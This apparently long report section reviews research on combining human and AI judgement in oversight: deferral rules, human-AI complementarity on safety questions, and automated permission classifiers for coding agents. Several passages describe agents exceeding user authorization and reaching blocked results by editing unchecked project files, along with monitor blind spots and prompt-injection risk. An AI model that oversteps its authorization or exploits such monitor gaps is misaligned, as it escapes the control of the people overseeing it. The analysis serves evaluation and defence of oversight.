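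Developers have several other ways to make inspections more independent. Lynch and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort transcripts from several companies' models. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models and edited transcripts to see whether different evidence changed what a model did. Neither method requires the model to describe its motives truthfully. But Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results and couldn't check all the grades by hand.

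Outside review helps most when the reviewers can choose what to examine. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came with a separate review by METR. METR also reviewed part of the August 2026 risk report, but for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it worked only from Anthropic's own document. Reviewers with only that document can find weak arguments but not missing transcripts. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing. For the break-ins, METR has an initial eight-week agreement that lets it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information.

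## Combining human and machine judgements, from 2020

AI developers have far more transcripts than people can read, so they need a way to choose which ones a person judges. Routing is a rule for deciding, case by case, whether to use the human or the machine answer. It splits a single stage of the work, usually assessing, between people and machines, whereas the allocations in earlier sections mostly assigned a whole stage to one or the other. Routing can be more accurate than the better judge alone, but only if people and the machine make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which of them is right.

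### When to ask a person

Suppose an error costs *L*, asking a person costs *c*, and the chances of a wrong answer are *m* for the machine and *h* for the person. Asking is worthwhile when

*mL* > *hL* + *c*, which is the same as *m* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

If a review costs 20, an error costs 1,000 and people are wrong 10% of the time, then a human decision costs 120 on average. The system should therefore ask a person whenever the machine's chance of error exceeds 12%. Asking saves an average of 30 when that chance is 15%, but wastes 70 when it is 5%.

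For severe hazards, the price of the review hardly matters. If an error costs 100,000, the threshold falls to 10.02%, almost all of which comes from the person's error rate. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's chance of error on each case. If the machine estimates a 5% chance of error but is wrong 20% of the time, it will keep cases that it should pass to the person.

### Why the rule needs refitting

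The 10% human error rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose people get 5% of 800 easy cases and 30% of 200 hard ones wrong, or 10% overall. A new machine then gets almost all the easy cases right and 20% of the hard ones wrong. Under the old 12% threshold, all 200 hard cases still go to people, at a total cost of 64,000. Leaving them to the machine would cost 40,000. The threshold for these cases should now be 32%.

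Two experiments found that people were less accurate on the cases where an AI system had low confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The human majority vote was correct on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 where the AI was least confident. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, human accuracy fell from 49.9% on a broad set of questions to 28.4% on those where the AI had low confidence. A developer should therefore measure people's error rate on the cases sent to them, and measure it again with each new model.

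People's accuracy changes even when the machine stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. Accuracy can also improve with practice. Individual fact-checkers in the experiments by Jain and colleagues improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third rounds.

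### Learning when to defer

The earliest methods let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty, as *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) recounts. They did not account for how good the person who received the case was. A 2018 method took the expert's own decisions into account, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

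1. Researchers collect past cases with both the correct answer and an expert's answer.
2. They give the model one extra option, "defer", beside the possible answers.
3. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case. It raises the score of "defer" only on cases that the expert got right.
4. In use, the system asks the expert when "defer" has the highest score.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this training problem is also the best possible rule, which is to ask the expert whenever they are at least as likely as the machine to be right. This is the cost rule when reviews are free. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that even the best possible classifier can benefit from asking, because the expert may have information that the classifier doesn't. For instance, a doctor who has examined the patient knows more than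 the scan shows.

Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues instead let the deferral rule depend on whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can send a tired radiologist fewer scans. Their method beat standard ones in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. It can track the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers, and only if the correct answer is soon known. Safety reviewers may wait months to learn whether they were right, or never learn.

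### The average result of working together

In a more common arrangement, a person sees the machine's answer and makes the final decision. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property and notes that the pair's answer can differ from both original answers, for example when they average two estimates.

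In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each comparison as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
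| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people working alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, pairing is least useful for the tasks organizations most want to automate, because machines already do better than people at those tasks.

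The losses may have shrunk over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect for studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same researchers' newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and found a difference of −0.35 for pairs compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. That figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Pairs did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

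Part of the problem may be that participants rarely learned whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants this feedback. The average difference was −0.31 when people saw the AI's explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they had both, though the latter result is also compatible with no benefit. This is only weak evidence that feedback works, because no study varied it experimentally, but it is a good reason to run that experiment.

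Conversing with an AI may also improve people's judgements. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people who worked on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with a weak model and 24 with a stronger one, and they improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve alone. In a separate dataset, people who received fixed advice with an explanation did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain all of the difference.

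### People and models on 3,957 safety questions

Few of those experiments involved overseeing AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put together 3,957 questions that resemble oversight work, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, one unaided and two with different kinds of AI help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

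The table compares unaided people with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The human answer would correct the model on 12.7% of questions, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. It would replace a correct model answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, which they call the risk. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever the human or the model had it, and would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would score 63.9%, slightly worse than the 65.3% from always using Sonnet.

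To beat Sonnet, a real router has to pick the human answer on more opportunity questions than risk questions. Picking it on half of the opportunity questions gains 6.35 points, but the router falls behind Sonnet if it also picks the human answer on more than 41% of the risk questions.

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with 13% if their mistakes had been unrelated. On the questions set aside for testing, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were more likely to get the same questions right and wrong (a correlation of 0.60) than people and either model were (0.41). Perfect routing would have scored 74.9% with the two models and at least 78.1% with people and one model. Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, so using another company's model as an inspector only partly solves the problem of shared blind spots.

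People would have less opportunity to correct a model's answers on tasks that models do well. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8% on it. At that accuracy, people could correct at most 4.2% of the answers.

### Why help led to fewer corrections

The first kind of help, called Top-N, showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from simply accepting the one Sonnet was most confident in. In the second kind, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People could edit those answers and then answered the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts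 further or drafted a final answer for people to review.

| People's accuracy | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-N, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 with subtasks. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would count the subtask method as an improvement, even though people corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. With Top-N, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% of all questions, which lowers a perfect router's score from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

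Automation bias is probably the explanation, and the records of what people saw support it. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report wasn't deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. The Top-N list included both answers, with a reason for calling the report an attempt to hide the basis for the trade. All three people who saw the list answered "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided group.

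The most worrying result for safety is that people missed more of the dangerous detailed instructions, which a household robot should have refused, when they had assistance. The miss rate was 10.3% without assistance, 18.8% with Top-N and 15.1% with subtasks.

### Why routing gained so little

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting that measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

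That comparison is demanding, because a developer may not know in advance which source is better on a given task. Over all 3,163 test questions, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. A simple rule scored 67.9% by following either Sonnet or unaided people, whichever gave more consistent answers. Choosing the better source for every question would have scored 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

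It would also be expensive, because comparing consistency requires three people to answer every question first. At the costs given at the start of this section, those answers cost 60 per question, and the extra accuracy saves 9. A rule based only on Sonnet's confidence sent about 10% of questions to people. It cost about 6 per question and saved about 7, though its gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance.

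The main difficulty is that the models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same model, the right answer would have the higher confidence 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the scores to match the models' overall accuracy didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

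Confidence is least useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. On dangerous household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right, so the consistency rule kept its answer. Another method used a language model to predict from each question whether people or the AI would do better. That method and the consistency rule both missed about 59% of the available human corrections in the three datasets on deception, sabotage and unsafe robot tasks. In the other five datasets, they both missed 3% or 4%.

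### Results by task

The next table covers the test questions. "Best rule" is the most accurate of three rules for routing questions between Sonnet and unaided people. It was chosen after the test, so its accuracy is slightly overstated.

| Task | People | Sonnet | Best rule | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive AI messages | 47% | 47% | 48% | 62% |
| Spotting sabotage by AI agents | 61% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
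| Refusing unsafe robot tasks | 85% | 78% | 79% | 88% |
| Searching for facts | 80% | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71% | 73% | 74% | 84% |
| Predicting which reply a user preferred | 46% | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 49% | 48% | 61% |
| Bias and fairness | 38% | 84% | 81% | 91% |

Routing clearly helped with factual searches, gaining 5 points. On the robot tasks it was worse than simply asking people. The bias and fairness result comes from only 58 questions, but people did so much worse there that nearly every human override would have been a mistake.

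People and Sonnet also tended to make opposite kinds of error. In a set of reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people made that mistake on two that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. On robot tasks with specific instructions, people refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at allowing safe tasks. A developer who cares more about misses than false alarms could therefore use people on the robot tasks and Sonnet on the trading reports, but would first have to confirm those patterns on new questions.

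### What the comparison can't establish

Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026. Their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Only 11 people did all the unaided robot questions, compared with 43 who used subtasks, so a few careful individuals could explain part of the difference in miss rates. It is also impossible to say whether the method or the model mattered more, because each kind of help came from a different model.

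Some of the help was worse than it needed to be because the assistants couldn't search the web, although the models they were compared with could on factual and cultural questions. The lack of web search probably explains much of the 26-point fall in people's accuracy when they used Top-N on factual searches. Some reference answers are also doubtful. For the reply preferences, the raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the original user had seen.

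Errors in handling the data nearly reversed some findings. On factual searches, older answers had raised the number of unaided votes to about seven per question, compared with three with help, and larger groups vote more accurately. On cultural knowledge questions, a program that read the answers discarded 26% of the unaided ones because of their format, but almost none from people using subtasks. The researchers corrected both problems. The large fall in corrections is probably real, because it appeared with both kinds of help and fits earlier experiments, but its exact size is uncertain.

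### Why routing worked for fact-checking

| Study | People | AI | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety questions | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Jain and colleagues got the clearest gain. Their AI rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of valid ratings that agreed. When that share was 62% or less, the system used the human answer. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would on new ones, but a range of other thresholds also worked. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well and every case was the same kind of task, both of which helped.

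Xu and colleagues found that people could correct few of the AI's errors, and found no good way to identify which ones. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and on deception tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors. The improvement of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about four questions out of 952. Splitting questions into subtasks didn't help with deception, apparently because the AI's subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues changed their version to keep the purpose of the task in view. Rishub Jain led all three projects. All three recruited members of the public through Prolific, so trained safety reviewers might do better.

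The type of help also mattered for fact-checking. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, their individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and didn't fall on those it had judged incorrectly. Routing sentences to people with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

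Once the fact-checkers had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked unaided. A developer who refits the routing threshold for each new model therefore also has to retest the help people receive.

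## Approving what AI agents do, 2025 and 2026

Participants in those experiments were paid to judge one question at a time, while a programmer who uses a coding agent has to judge its actions while doing other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. By November 2026, a classifier made most of those decisions by default.

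### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. The company attributes much of this high acceptance rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they are repeated. Mitchell and colleagues also reported this effect.

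A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions, but they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Users' settings show that, for many of them, the realistic alternative to a machine reviewer was no reviewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent, had allowed every command beginning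 with "python", which can run any program.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and haven't necessarily given up oversight. In this report's terms, they have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

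The reasons for interrupting give that conclusion only limited support. The most common was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that Claude was about to do something dangerous. Many corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many hazards users catch. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

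A person watching an agent can't stop a harmful command that finishes before they read it, but irreversible actions are fairly rare. Claude classified a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though nobody could check the underlying data by hand.

### How the classifier decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", which replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check. The check works as follows.

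1. **Allowed tools.** Claude Code lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also follows the user's own narrow rules, but suspends broad ones that would allow any code to run.
2. **Project edits.** The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review or undo the edits.
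3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. **Return to a human.** A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

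In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This fits the evidence from the break-in by Mythos 5, in which a monitor flagged far more of the actions when it didn't have access to Mythos 5's reasoning. Removing the results also keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4187, the classifier doesn't have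 the list that shows whose job that is.

The classifier took over noticing, judging and acting all at once for the actions it examines, rather than one at a time in that order, and people became the fallback.

### Errors in 10,000 actions

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

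| | False alarm rate | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous in the overeager way. On average, the results would be these.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
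| Dangerous actions allowed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

The slower stage avoids about 809 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. On these numbers, the fast filter alone would be better only if a dangerous action did nearly 800 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to imagine on a bank's live database, since a false alarm usually means one retry. But if a tool blocked one harmless action in 12, many users would go back to switching off the checks.

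The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

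### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how carefully people check approval requests. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

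Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
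| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore gains only 0.6 percentage points, which is the "opportunity" in the previous section's terms. If human and machine mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught 6, probably because those commands looked less dangerous to both.

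Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the older findings about people who watch for rare events, though part of the decline may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

Anthropic designed this test of its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Someone protecting their own company's database has more reason to read each command, but may also face many more requests in a working day than a tester does in one session.

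These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how people perform at work. The classifier would probably still catch more dangerous commands than ordinary users in routine use, because they would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match it. The test is much weaker evidence about an expert who carefully reviews one important action. It also didn't compare false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

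### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions provides weaker evidence. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode.

Those percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have appeared in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

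Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still allows 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore good evidence about the models, but it provides almost no information about how much protection the classifier adds.

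### The new default and the advice to check by hand

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Exceptions include unattended automated runs and a configuration for American health privacy rules.

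Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own test, in which people caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The advice can make sense if the person checks a few actions that they understand well. But auto mode replaces approval requests with the classifier, so a user who returns to manual approval loses the classifier's check. Using both checks would be safer for the highest-stakes actions.

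Some companies have arranged something close to that. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three of Anthropic's customers.

- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he checks each comment before it goes out.
- At Gusto, a business software company, an engineer switches to manual checks for live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.
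- At Garner Health, the head of platform engineering configured auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people.

Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so their experience isn't evidence that auto mode works well in general. It does illustrate a sensible division of work. A person who sees five requests a day, all about live systems or other people, is less likely to develop approval fatigue than one who sees 200 about routine commands.

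### OpenAI's version

OpenAI introduced a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

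Auto-review denied 90.3% of a set of invented overeager actions. But the researchers warn that people trying to deceive it had sometimes succeeded, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Where the 81% miss rate comes from

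Auto mode did far worse in an independent test than in Anthropic's own. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request had a clear goal but didn't fully specify what the agent could touch or how much damage it might do. The requests involved deleting old branches and files, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services.

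The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization and allowed the other 115, a miss rate of 81%.

Many of the misses were actions the classifier never examined. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without checking them. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits of this kind.

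The classifier examined the other 91 unauthorized actions and missed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the authorized actions that it examined. It examined 64% of all the unauthorized actions and caught 30% of those, so by the formula for incomplete searches in the section on AI models, its overall miss rate was 1 − 0.64 × 0.30, or 81%. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%, because Anthropic had decided that the classifier didn't need to examine project edits.

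### Rules that the user never stated

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same 128 requests. It found another reason for the high miss rate.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
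| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each system judged its own agent's actions, so the rows aren't a fair ranking of the three. More importantly, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified whose files to delete. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker allowed it.

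Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify what the agent could change, such as files in the development area that belong to a particular person and project. They had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, with the rule | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
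| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence lowered both error rates because it gave the checkers information they had lacked. Stronger models didn't help in the same way. When the researchers substituted a stronger model in Claude Code, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The substitution also raised false alarms from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorized actions.

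When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none tried an unauthorized action in 384 runs. Stating the rules therefore prevented such attempts, leaving none for the checker to catch.

Real users will get less benefit than this because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. A user who forgets to mention a colleague's files when making a request may also forget them when writing a rule. An organization could put common limits in its settings once, or the agent could ask when the limits are unclear.

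Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized and medium-risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible, which does not make an action authorized.

### Why these miss rates can't be compared

All the figures in the next table describe Claude Code's auto mode.

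| Test set | Dangerous cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% |

A classifier's miss rate depends on how hard the test cases are. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of obvious dangers and 80% of ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 12.5% if 90% of the test cases are obvious, but 72.5% if only 10% are.

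The definition of a dangerous action also matters. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous no matter who had asked for them. In the ambiguous tasks, an action could be dangerous solely because of a rule the checker had never seen. Researchers also differ in which actions they count. The 81% figure includes file edits that skipped the classifier, while the 70% figure from the same experiment excludes them.

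Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests use different kinds of work. The 17% comes from the 52 selected cases, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate for production traffic. Only the 0.4% false alarm rate comes from a sample of ordinary work. Nobody has published auto mode's miss rate on ordinary traffic. Measuring it would require finding the dangerous actions that both the classifier and the users overlooked.

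Results can vary even on identical cases. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 unauthorized actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Results can also change when the product is updated. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

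Comparisons within one test avoid most of these problems. The August test compared people with the classifier on the same commands, and Yang and colleagues compared the same actions with and without a stated rule. The differences found in these comparisons are more informative than any single miss rate in the table.

### RADAR and low-risk code

A colleague usually reviews a programmer's code change before it reaches users. AI has strained this step as well. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a human reviewer.

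For code written by AI, RADAR normally applies three checks in order. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and only changes below a set risk level continue. Finally, a language model reads the code and must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that passes goes live after a delay in which a person can still reject it.

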